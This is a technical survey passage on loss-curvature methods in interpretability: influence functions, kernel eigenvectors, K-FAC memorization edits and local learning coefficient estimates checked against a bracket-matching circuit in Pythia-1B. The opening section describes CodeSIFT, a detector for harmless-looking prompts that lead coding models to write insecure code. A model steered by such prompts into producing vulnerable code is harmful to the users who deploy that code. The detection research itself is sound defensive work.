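Quinzan and colleagues use influence functions to detect prompts that look harmless but lead a coding model to write insecure code. Their method, CodeSIFT, samples the model's responses to each prompt and computes the length of H⁻¹g′ for each response. This length estimates how far the weights would have to move to accommodate the response. CodeSIFT then uses a statistical test to check whether the average length is higher for a batch of prompts than for a set of known benign prompts.

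The curvature estimate is very rough. It covers only the MLP weights, keeps one of the two Kronecker factors for each weight matrix and comes from just 100 code samples. Quinzan and colleagues argue that its errors affect both sets of prompts equally and so cancel in the comparison. That holds only if the errors are unrelated to whether a prompt is malicious.

They tested three coding models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 400 malicious and 400 benign prompts that they wrote. AUROC is the probability that a contaminated batch scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. For prompts about authentication, AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 at the lowest contamination rate and was close to 1 when 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. For prompts about cloud infrastructure, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model.

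Quinzan and colleagues varied the significance level from 1% to 9%, and the false positive rate stayed close to it. At 1%, a service that checked 10,000 clean batches a day would get about 100 false alarms. They don't report how many contaminated batches the test misses at that level, and it can't be worked out from the AUROC alone. All the benign prompts came from one collection, so harmless batches of unfamiliar code might well trigger more false alarms.

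CodeSIFT was more reliable than three tools that scan code for known weaknesses, some of which did worse than chance. But the comparison did not include the length of the gradient without curvature. Unusual code may produce long gradients, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the detection depends on the curvature estimate. The test also applies only to batches and can't identify which prompts in a batch are malicious.

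## Features and memorized content read from leading and trailing directions

Influence functions use curvature to find relevant training documents, but some researchers try to interpret the eigenvectors themselves. Lin looks for learned features in the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire look for memorized text in the weight directions with the least curvature.

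### From kernel eigenvectors to features

A feature here is a property of the input that a network has learned to detect, such as whether the next word should be a verb. A kernel eigenvector can be a candidate feature because it assigns a number to every input. If ψ is an eigenvector over the inputs x₁ to x_N, the sum Σₙ ψ(xₙ)K(xₙ, x) extends it to a new input x.

To compute eigenvectors, Lin either flattens the kernel into a square matrix or keeps only the N × N kernel for a single output. Either version can be restricted to the parameters of one layer. When the kernel is too large to store, Lin approximates the k leading eigenvectors with 2k Lanczos steps.

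Lin compares a single eigenvector with a known feature by taking the absolute cosine similarity between the eigenvector and the feature's values on the same inputs. For groups of eigenvectors, Lin uses the subspace overlap that Fernandez and colleagues used for the Hessian, but does not divide by the dimension. A 28-dimensional set of features that lies entirely within the span of the eigenvectors therefore scores 28.

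### Two blocks of 56

Lin trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Such networks learn a known algorithm. The first layer computes sines and cosines of 2πka/29 and 2πkb/29 for k from 1 to 14. Squaring the results produces waves in a + b and a − b, and the output layer combines the waves in a + b so that they reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Each of the 14 frequencies has a sine and a cosine, which gives 28 features for each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

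The trained network's kernel has two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, with a sharp drop after each. The first block contains the features for a and b, with an overlap of about 27.5 out of 28 for a. The second contains the features for a + b and a − b, with an overlap of about 26.5 for a + b. Random vectors have an overlap of about 1.8, close to the 56 × 28/841 = 1.86 expected by chance for 841 inputs.

The 28 waves in a span every function of a that averages to zero. The high overlap in the first result therefore shows that the block contains functions that depend only on a, but not that the network represents them as waves.

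The first block also exists before training. Lin explains this with a formula for the first layer's kernel, which contains the inner product of the two inputs. Each input is all zeros except for a 1 marking a and a 1 marking b, so the inner product counts how many of the two numbers match. If the rest of the formula is constant, we can multiply the kernel by a function h(a) that averages to zero. The 29 inputs with the same a contribute 29h(a), while the 29 with the same b include each value of a once and contribute zero. So h is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 29. There are 28 independent functions like this for a and 28 for b, which accounts for all 56. The data encoding and the architecture can therefore produce a nearly perfect alignment without any learning.

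The second block is better evidence of learning. Its alignment with the waves in a + b starts small and rises as the network begins to generalize. Together, the waves in a + b and a − b span the products of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. These products fill only 56 of the 784 dimensions spanned by products of waves at any two frequencies, and random weights would mix all 784. But the waves in a + b also span every function of the correct answer that averages to zero, so part of the alignment may only show that the kernel has come to reflect the labels.

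Lin also trained one-layer transformers on this task. Each transformer learned to use a few frequencies, which differed from run to run. In a run that used frequencies 1 and 12, the leading eigenvectors of the layerwise kernels had overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4 with features at those frequencies, while random vectors had overlaps of at most 0.16. The dataset can't explain this match, because all frequencies are equivalent in it.

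The kernel may be unnecessary for some layers, though. Lin's formulas show that for this model's unembedding matrix and MLP output matrix, the kernel for a single output is a constant times the inner products of the activations entering the matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, would therefore give the same eigenvectors if applied without subtracting the mean.

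The overlaps detect Fourier features but do not explain how they form. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a mechanism that does not use the kernel, for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Neurons stay almost inactive until one aligns with the remaining error and grows rapidly, which adds a feature. On modular addition, the networks acquire Fourier features in decreasing order of coefficient magnitude.

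The first version of Lin's *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025) included another toy network, which had to store many features in a small hidden layer, but the current version leaves this experiment out. It reported that the kernel's ranked eigenvalues dropped sharply at two positions, one matching the number of features the network could reconstruct and the other matching the total number of features. The eigenvectors matched the features after a rescaling based on each feature's importance in the loss, which an analyst wouldn't know for a language model.

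### Grammar features in Gemma

The test closest to practical interpretability uses Gemma-3-270M, a small language model with 18 layers. Lin took 1,024 windows of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used a grammar tagger to label the next word. The labels covered eight parts of speech and six other features, such as past tense and plural number.

For each layer, Lin computed 25 leading eigenvectors of the kernel for the MLP's output matrix. Each eigenvector had 640 numbers per window, which Lin reduced to one using its leading singular vector. The baseline was the 25 leading PCA directions of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. For each grammar feature, Lin used half of the windows to choose the best direction from any layer and the other half to score that direction by AUROC. AUROC here is the probability that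 a window with the feature scores higher than one without it.

The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, all except third person, with an average gain of about 0.03. The largest gain was for plural number, at 0.80 against 0.72. On three new samples of windows, the kernel did better in 36 of 41 comparisons.

The advantage is fairly consistent, but its cause is unclear because the kernel and the baseline use different activations. The kernel for a weight matrix combines the activations entering that matrix with gradients, which measure how its output affects the predictions. For the MLP's output matrix, the entering activations are the MLP's internal activations, while the baseline used the residual stream. Running PCA on the MLP's internal activations would show how much the gradients add.

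It is also unclear what some of the eigenvectors detect. One in layer 16 almost perfectly separates windows where the next word is an infinitive from other windows. Of its 20 highest-scoring windows, 15 end in "to" and the other five end in "didn't", "didn't even" or "can". A detector for the last word or two would give much the same ranking.

Lin notes that these results are correlational, since no experiment changed an eigenvector's direction in the model and measured the effect on its behaviour. This is a serious gap because *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) finds that the most selective features in language models are often not the ones with the largest causal effect.

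### Shortcuts among the leading directions

A leading eigenvector may also represent something the network should not have learned. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the image dataset Waterbirds, for example, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well in training by using the background.

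They prove their main results for linear networks trained on clustered data. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the direction of cluster k has the eigenvalue

λₖ = σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²,

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ is its mean and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Under squared loss, the size of that direction's weight in the trained network is πₖ‖μₖ‖/λₖ.

Suppose two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, their means have length 1, and the variance within each cluster, σ², is 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the common direction seven times as fast as the rare one. Its final weights are 0.90 for the common direction and 0.33 for the rare one. Both weights would be 1 if there were no variance within the clusters, so this variance is why the preference for the common feature persists after training.

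For real images, Lim and colleagues measure how well a set of labels g aligns with the empirical kernel:

gᵀKg/(‖g‖²‖K‖_F).

In a pretrained image classifier further trained on Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrity faces, the kernel aligned better with shortcut labels than with the correct ones. The shortcut labels were chosen by inspecting the network's test predictions. The experiment therefore confirms that the kernel aligns with rules the network follows, but it doesn't test whether an analyst could discover an unknown shortcut from the kernel alone.

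Scoring a suspected shortcut takes little compute. Because K = JJᵀ, the numerator is the squared length of Jᵀg, which requires one backward derivative. The denominator cancels when we compare two sets of labels of equal length. But Lim and colleagues found that the score can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the correct labels. A large eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee a large influence on the output, because lengthening a cluster's mean raises its eigenvalue but can reduce its weight in the trained network.

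### Why memorized text can look flat

Language models can reproduce long passages from their training data. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which can generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words.

Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorized examples. If a model relies on a precise combination of weights to recall a passage, a small change to that combination greatly raises the loss on that passage. But the combination differs from passage to passage, so averaging the curvature over a large dataset dilutes each passage's contribution.

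For example, suppose a memorized continuation of 48 tokens appears once in a sample of 20 million tokens, and each of its tokens has a curvature of 1,000 along the continuation's own weight direction. If no other text uses that direction, its average curvature is 1,000 × 48/20,000,000 = 0.0024. A direction with a curvature of only 1 on every token averages 1, about 400 times as much. Averaging therefore dilutes the individual directions. Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel, but that would require negative curvature, and no example contributes any to the Fisher matrix.

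### Removing the flattest components

Merullo and colleagues tested this idea on OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and collected K-FAC's input covariance A and output-gradient covariance B for each MLP weight matrix W. With eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of B, the matrix is a sum of simple components,

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

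K-FAC estimates the curvature along each component as the product of the two eigenvalues. The edit keeps the components with the largest products, enough to account for 60% of the total, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. It changes two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

Before the model was edited, the flattest half of the input directions at the layer 22 MLP responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

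They compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet, a supervised method, uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. The SVD method deletes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
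|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit outperforms the supervised method, BalancedSubnet, mainly on the quotes, which come from a different source than BalancedSubnet's training passages. Neither method fully erases the memorized text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted where the prompt started, the average length of the recited text after the K-FAC edit doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

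The edit also damaged abilities that the supervised method mostly preserved:

| Task | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

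In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It recalled facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as the original, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives was 78% lower than the original's.

These losses suggest that low average curvature is a sign of narrow use, and that memorized text is only one kind of narrowly used content. To explain the arithmetic errors, Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The edit would damage the model's arithmetic in either case, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

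### How much depends on the curvature ordering

The edit is stronger evidence than an overlap score because it is an intervention. It shows that recitation depends on the removed components, and that most of the tested reasoning depends on them much less. The SVD edit, which uses no data to rank directions, did about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't show that curvature is the best way to find these components.

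Other experiments favour the K-FAC ordering. On the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the model recited 28% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 40% after the SVD edit, at similar perplexity. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, both edits reduced recall of the wrong labels from 82% to 3.5%, but the K-FAC edit raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%, while the SVD edit raised it to 67.8%.

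Merullo and colleagues used labelled memorized text to choose which layers to edit, so the procedure isn't entirely unsupervised. The ranking also ignores the size of each component's coefficient. In the K-FAC approximation, removing a component with coefficient Cᵢⱼ and curvature λ changes the model's predictions by about ½Cᵢⱼ²λ. A flat component with a large coefficient can therefore matter more than a sharper one with a small coefficient. Removing randomly chosen components with the same total squared coefficient would help isolate the effect of curvature.

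The two approaches also require very different linear algebra. Lin needs only the leading eigenvectors, which Lanczos finds quickly if their eigenvalues are well separated from the rest. For Gemma, each vector has 1,024 × 640 = 655,360 entries, so all 50 Lanczos vectors for a layer fit in about 130 megabytes.

Each MLP matrix in OLMo-2 7B has about 45 million components, and the edit has to sort all of them. Lanczos can't do this, because it represents flat directions only in large groups. K-FAC provides an eigenvalue for every component, but the accuracy of the order depends on how well its assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent holds.

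Memorized text may badly violate this independence assumption. Suppose one input direction and one output-gradient direction each appear with size 1 on one token in 10,000, always together. The true average curvature of that component is 0.0001, but K-FAC multiplies the two frequencies and gets 0.00000001. For a second component whose directions each appear with size 1 on one token in 100, independently of each other, the true value and K-FAC's estimate are both 0.0001. K-FAC would thus estimate the first component to be 10,000 times flatter than the second, although their true curvatures are equal.

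This error could help the edit by pushing rare, specific associations further down the ranking. In that case, part of the edit's success would come from the factorization rather than from curvature. Repeating the edit with EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues would test this. Rounding errors in the smallest eigenvalues matter less, since the edit depends only on which side of the cutoff each component falls.

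### Exact Fisher matrices

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer in small networks instead of using the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 noise images with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights along its leading Fisher eigenvectors.

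With about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images as it had been trained to. The effect can therefore occur without K-FAC. But in the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together as the number of eigenvectors increased, so the two could not be separated this way.

The results also depended on the data used to rank the directions. In a second experiment, 10% of the training images had wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues ranked directions across all layers using only correctly labelled images, the leading directions favoured the correct labels. Including the mislabelled images removed this pattern from the combined ranking, although it remained visible in some individual layers. For a language model, an analyst usually can't compile a sample known to contain no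 memorized text.

Small transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt first generalized and then memorized the training rules when the training set contained too few of them. Keeping only the leading directions of one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block made the model worse.

Their theory explains how useful content can be lost along with memorized content. In a linear model with d uninformative features of variance 1 and about n training examples, a useful feature blends into the flat directions if its variance is below roughly 1 + √(d/n), which is 1.5 for d = 500 and n = 2,000. Removing the flat directions then removes part of the useful feature too. If few labels are wrong, keeping every direction works best. The theory fits the damage to rare facts in OLMo-2, although Bernstein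 and colleagues caution that the separation between layers may be qualitatively different in larger models.

### Using flat directions for new content

Researchers have also used the K-FAC ordering to decide where to write new information into language models. *CrispEdit* (2026) projects each update into low-curvature directions so that teaching a model new facts does less damage to its existing abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) keeps the whole weight change in low-curvature directions throughout training, for both learning and unlearning. It uses the curvature of those directions and the size of the change to derive a local bound on the damage.

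These methods treat flat directions as spare capacity, but the OLMo-2 experiments show that some of these directions already hold facts and arithmetic skills. A direction can be flat and still hold such content, because content needed for few examples in the sample adds little to the average curvature. An edit along such a direction might therefore erase a rare fact while leaving the average loss almost unchanged.

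Averages are also a poor guide to individual memories. Bernstein and colleagues stress that keeping only the leading directions can't make a model forget a chosen example. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. A gap between the curvature on training and validation images marked when a model began to memorize, but curvature at a single training image didn't reflect how often the model copied it.

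## Curvature compared with a known circuit

The experiments on kernel eigenvectors and flat directions had no independent account of the model's mechanism to check their results against. Ji and colleagues produced such an account for the language model Pythia-1B by identifying, without using curvature, which of its components match brackets. They then measured the curvature of every component at 154 checkpoints and compared it with the effect of removing that component.

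The study also tests the local learning coefficient (LLC), which several research groups use to track what a network learns. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions.

### How the LLC counts directions

Let K(u) be the rise in loss when the weights move by u from a trained solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby displacements for which K(u) is below ε. As ε shrinks,

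V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC.

With a single weight and K = u², the condition K < ε allows |u| < ε^½, so λ = ½. With K = u⁴, it allows |u| < ε^¼, so λ = ¼. Dividing ε by 10,000 makes the quadratic interval 100 times narrower but the quartic one only 10 times narrower, which is why a quartic direction adds half as much to λ. A completely flat direction adds nothing because its interval doesn't shrink. The exponents of independent directions add, so a model whose loss is quadratic in each of its d weights has λ = d/2.

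The LLC doesn't depend on steepness, since 100u² also gives λ = ½. Rescaling weights in ways that preserve the function therefore leaves the LLC unchanged, though it can change the eigenvalues. But the LLC also doesn't measure how much a component matters. If a model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean sθ, then at θ = 1 the LLC is ½ for every positive s, while setting θ to zero changes the prediction by a KL divergence of s²/2, which can be very small or very large depending on s.

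The Hessian can miss a constraint that the LLC detects. For K = u²v², every second derivative is zero at the origin, but the region where K < ε lies close to the two axes. Its area shrinks roughly as ε^½ log(1/ε), so λ = ½.

### From sampling to a formula

Exact LLCs are available for very few networks, so researchers estimate them by sampling. They draw displacements u with probability density proportional to

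exp(−τK(u) − ‖u‖²/2r²),

and compute q = τ × (the average of K(u)). The inverse temperature τ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and the radius r keeps it near the trained weights. As τ grows, q approaches λ if the volume law holds where the samples lie. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step it moves the weights a little way down a mini-batch gradient, pulls them slightly back towards their starting point and adds random noise.

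A quadratic loss needs no sampler. If K has curvatures μᵢ along its eigenvectors, then K = ½Σμᵢuᵢ² and each uᵢ has a Gaussian distribution with variance r²/(1 + τr²μᵢ). Substituting this into the average gives

q = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ/(1 + τr²μᵢ).

A direction with τr²μ = 100 adds 0.495 to q, one with τr²μ = 1 adds 0.25, and one with τr²μ = 0.01 adds about 0.005. The estimate is half a soft count of the directions with curvature above 1/(τr²). This count is the effective dimension that determines how far one can compress gradients for influence functions, with 1/(τr²) as the damping constant. When τr² is small, q is about ½τr² times the trace.

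Stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate the sum directly by applying the formula to each Ritz value, multiplying each result by its Ritz weight, and adding the products. The same Lanczos runs give q for every choice of τ and r.

### A circuit for matching brackets

The task uses strings with four kinds of brackets, nested up to 16 deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves this by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so every intermediate step has a correct value. Where the next token was a closing bracket, Pythia-1B's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among only the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

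Pythia-1B has 16 layers with eight attention heads and one MLP each, or 144 components. Using ablations, probes and interventions on single paths between components, Ji and colleagues assigned roles to 26 of them:

- The MLP and all eight heads in the first layer encode the current token.
- The next five MLPs and three heads update a representation of the stack.
- Five later heads read off which type of bracket has to close.
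- One MLP converts the type into a closing bracket.
- The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

They identified 24 activation directions that encode the stack. Removing these directions from the outputs of the components that update the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58% and 63%. The identified directions account for most, but not all, of the model's preference for the correct bracket. When the outputs of 24 components were restricted to the directions identified for the token, stack, position and answer, the correct bracket kept 76% of its average lead over an incorrect one.

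For the curvature measurements, K was the KL divergence between the original predictions and those with one component's weights displaced. The Hessian of K is that component's block of the Fisher matrix. Running four probes of 32 Lanczos steps for each of 144 components at each of 154 checkpoints took about 2.8 million matrix-vector products. Full reorthogonalization was feasible because even the largest component, with 34 million weights, needs only 8.6 gigabytes to store its 32 Lanczos vectors at double precision.

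Ji and colleagues also defined a neighbourhood in which the predictions barely change, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and further limits on loss, accuracy and the size of the displacement. In this neighbourhood, the LLC estimate came almost entirely from curvature. At τr² = 10,000, the correction for quartic terms was typically 0.03% of the estimate.

However, the count never leveled off. Each tenfold increase in τr² between 10,000 and 1,000,000 raised it about fourfold, because the spectrum has no gap between constrained and free directions. Any count of "effective parameters" based on such a spectrum therefore depends on the temperature.

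### What the curvature tracked

The main test was whether a component's curvature and ablation effect changed at the same time. The ablation effect was the KL divergence caused by setting the component's output to zero. For each component, Ji and colleagues computed a rank correlation between the changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for training step, loss and weight size. The table gives medians over components. The last column uses the median ablation effect across the model instead of each component's own.

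| Curvature measure | All 144 | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Against the model-wide median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Soft count at τr² = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace correlates with its ablation effect, and a second set of strings gave nearly the same correlations. But the trace follows the median ablation effect across the model almost as well as it follows the component's own. Pairing a component's trace with the ablation effect of a randomly chosen other component still gives a correlation of 0.26. The trace is therefore better evidence of when the model is changing than of where. It does carry some local information, because for 82% of components the trace correlated better with the component's own ablation effect than it typically did with those of other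 components.

A component's trace can also change because of weights in other layers. Ji and colleagues combined neighbouring checkpoints, taking a component's own weights, the layers before it and the layers after it each from either checkpoint. On average, the later layers accounted for 44% of the change in the trace, the earlier layers for 35% and the component itself for 21%. Late in training, the traces rose because of changes in the earlier layers, while changes in the components' own weights lowered them on balance.

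The soft count is more specific to each component, but it does poorly on the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which raises the trace but not the count. The same happens in the Gaussian example with mean sθ as s grows. The 0.09 figure excludes what the trace already explains, so it means that the count adds little to the trace for these components, not that the two quantities are unrelated.

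### Why the gain Fisher does so well

When a component's output is multiplied by 1 + g, the gain Fisher is the second derivative of the resulting KL divergence with respect to g at g = 0. For small g, the divergence is therefore about ½g² times the gain Fisher. Setting g = −1 removes the output, which is the ablation used in the comparison.

The gain Fisher and the ablation effect therefore measure the same path, one at its start and the other at its end. If the divergence were exactly quadratic along this path, the correlation would be 1 by arithmetic. A correlation of 0.97 shows that small steps usually predict the effect of the full step, but it isn't independent evidence that weight-space geometry reveals mechanisms. The correlation is also lower for the circuit, at 0.80, where an analyst would most want to rely on the prediction.

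The gain Fisher implicitly uses zero as a replacement value, because shrinking an output moves it towards zero, although Ji and colleagues present the measure as needing no replacement value. A component that always writes the same constant could therefore have a large gain Fisher, even though replacing its output with its average would change nothing. The choice of replacement value matters in Pythia-1B, where setting the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero reduced the right bracket's lead by 1.78 logits, while replacing them with their averages at each position reduced it by only 0.14.

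The gain Fisher could still save computation. One backward pass, with labels sampled from the model, can give an unbiased but noisy estimate for all 144 components, whereas ablation takes a forward pass for each.

### Components that back each other up

Curvature and single ablations can both miss weights that matter jointly. For example, f(a, b) = a + b − ab outputs 1 at a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The derivatives at a = b = 1 are 1 − b = 0 with respect to a and 1 − a = 0 with respect to b, so the Jacobian, G and the tangent kernel are all zero. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², so the Hessian is also zero. Every curvature measure would therefore classify both weights as unused. The LLC of the pair is ½, but the quadratic formula for estimating it gives zero.

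The eight first-layer heads in Pythia-1B behaved somewhat like this for part of training. At step 32,000, removing all eight together reduced the right bracket's lead by 2.80, out of 3.55. Removing them one at a time gave reductions that added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33, so the heads had largely stopped compensating for one another. An analyst who removed one head at a time would have seen the group become important long after it did.

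The sum of the heads' Fisher traces did not track the joint effect either. It was lowest at step 6,000, while the joint effect peaked at step 15,000, and the correlation between their changes was 0.03. Ji and colleagues contrast this with a correlation of 0.71 for the sum of the single-head effects, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.71 uses KL divergence and the 0.03 uses the right bracket's lead. When both use the lead, the correlation for the single-head effects is 0.22, and its 95% interval overlaps the one for the Fisher traces.

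Measuring the group's curvature jointly doesn't solve the problem. For a quadratic loss, the soft count of a group can't exceed the sum of its members' counts. For example, if K = (u + v)², each weight counts as one constrained direction on its own, but the two together also count as only one. The joint count for the eight heads was 5.8% below the sum of their individual counts. Redundancy makes the effect of ablating the heads together larger than the sum of their individual effects, so a small deficit in the count is at best an indirect sign of redundancy.

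Higher derivatives can show how changing one component alters the model's response to another. For pairs in the circuit, a measure of this kind correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the non-additive part of the effect of ablating both components, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs, so the signal is real but weak. The 144 components also form nearly 4 trillion possible groups of eight, so another method is needed to choose which groups to test.

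### From bracket strings to ordinary text

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also compared how curvature and ablation ranked the 144 components. On the bracket strings, the rank correlation between the LLC estimate and the ablation effect was 0.64. On brackets in natural text it was 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18. (The estimate used τr² = 10 and had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so this is really a test of the trace.)

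The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text. But the model's mechanisms for the two kinds of input were at least partly related. Removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, and the ranking of components by ablation effect was fairly similar for both, with a correlation of 0.67.

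The agreement also depends on the choice of coordinates. The main comparison perturbed each weight matrix in proportion to its typical weight. When Ji and colleagues instead perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. These results don't show that curvature fails on natural text, but an analyst without ablation results could not have known which coordinates to use.

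### Samplers that leave the neighbourhood

Many published LLC estimates come from SGLD. Ji and colleagues checked how far its samples move in Pythia-1B. Each update with step size η adds noise of size √η to every weight, so after s steps the noise alone moves a weight by about √(ηs). For η = 0.000025 and 160 steps, that is 0.063, which is 2.6 times the size of a typical weight in the median matrix.

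They ran 48 chains for each setting, covering five components and the full model at four checkpoints. The distances below are medians relative to the typical weight. The last column shows the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint. This loss was 1.38 before sampling.

| Setting | Distance moved | Chains still in the neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, η = 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
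| Standard, η = 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Ji and colleagues' own SGLD sweep | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull back to the start | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The predictions had changed as well as the weights, with median KL divergences of 1.6 to 3.3 for the first three settings, against a limit of 0.02 for the neighbourhood. Distance alone would not be a fault, since weights can move a long way along flat directions without changing the predictions. At the smaller standard step size, the gradient also fine-tuned the model on the sampled data. The loss fell below its starting value, so most of the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

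The strong pull toward the trained weights keeps the chain local, but it overwhelms the gradient, so the samples are just Gaussian noise around those weights. Averaging K over this noise gives ½r² times the trace, so SGLD becomes an indirect form of Hutchinson's estimator.

A chain that greatly raises the model's loss can still produce a plausible learning curve. If it always ends at about the same high loss, the estimate is roughly τ × (constant − current loss), which rises whenever training lowers the loss. In Ji and colleagues' sweep, full-model estimates had a 0.99 correlation with negative loss over training. Assuming a constant final loss explained 92% of the variation in these estimates across all checkpoints, but only 49% from step 2,000 on.

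Other researchers have published LLC-based results for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. Ji and colleagues showed that standard settings don't guarantee a local measurement, but they tested SGLD on only one model and did not rerun the earlier studies, so they haven't shown that those estimates are wrong. If a chain left the neighbourhood, its estimate may be repeatable and even useful, but it describes how the model responds to heavy noise. Reporting the KL divergence of the sampled models would show whether a study's measurement was local.

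### Stages of learning and compressibility

There is evidence that LLC estimates are informative. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, where the cheese was often in the top-left corner. In a typical run, the mouse at first moved up or left at random, then took a fixed route to the corner that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, the regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose.

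The theory predicts this pattern for Bayesian learning, which favors the solution with the lowest value of roughly nG + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, G is the solution's regret, and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose a simple policy has 0.01 more regret than a complex one, but its learning coefficient is lower by 10. Bayesian learning favors the simple policy until n/log n reaches 10/0.01 = 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. How closely gradient descent follows Bayesian learning is still an open question.

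Unlike those from the failed Pythia chains, these estimates are probably more than an inverted copy of the regret. In the final phase, the LLC estimate gradually fell in every run although the regret hardly changed.

Attempts to predict the timing of transitions have been less successful. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks on modular addition, 168 of which moved from memorizing to generalizing. A larger drop in nG + λ log n tended to go with a shorter transition time, as he had predicted, but the relationship was weak. In a second toy system, the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions.

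For language models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used compression as an independent check. It proved that, under certain conditions, a code that sends a model and then the data is about λ log n longer than the ideal code. For n = 1,000,000 examples, each quadratic direction adds about ½ log₂ n, or 10 bits, and each quartic direction adds about 5 bits, because its weight needs less precision.

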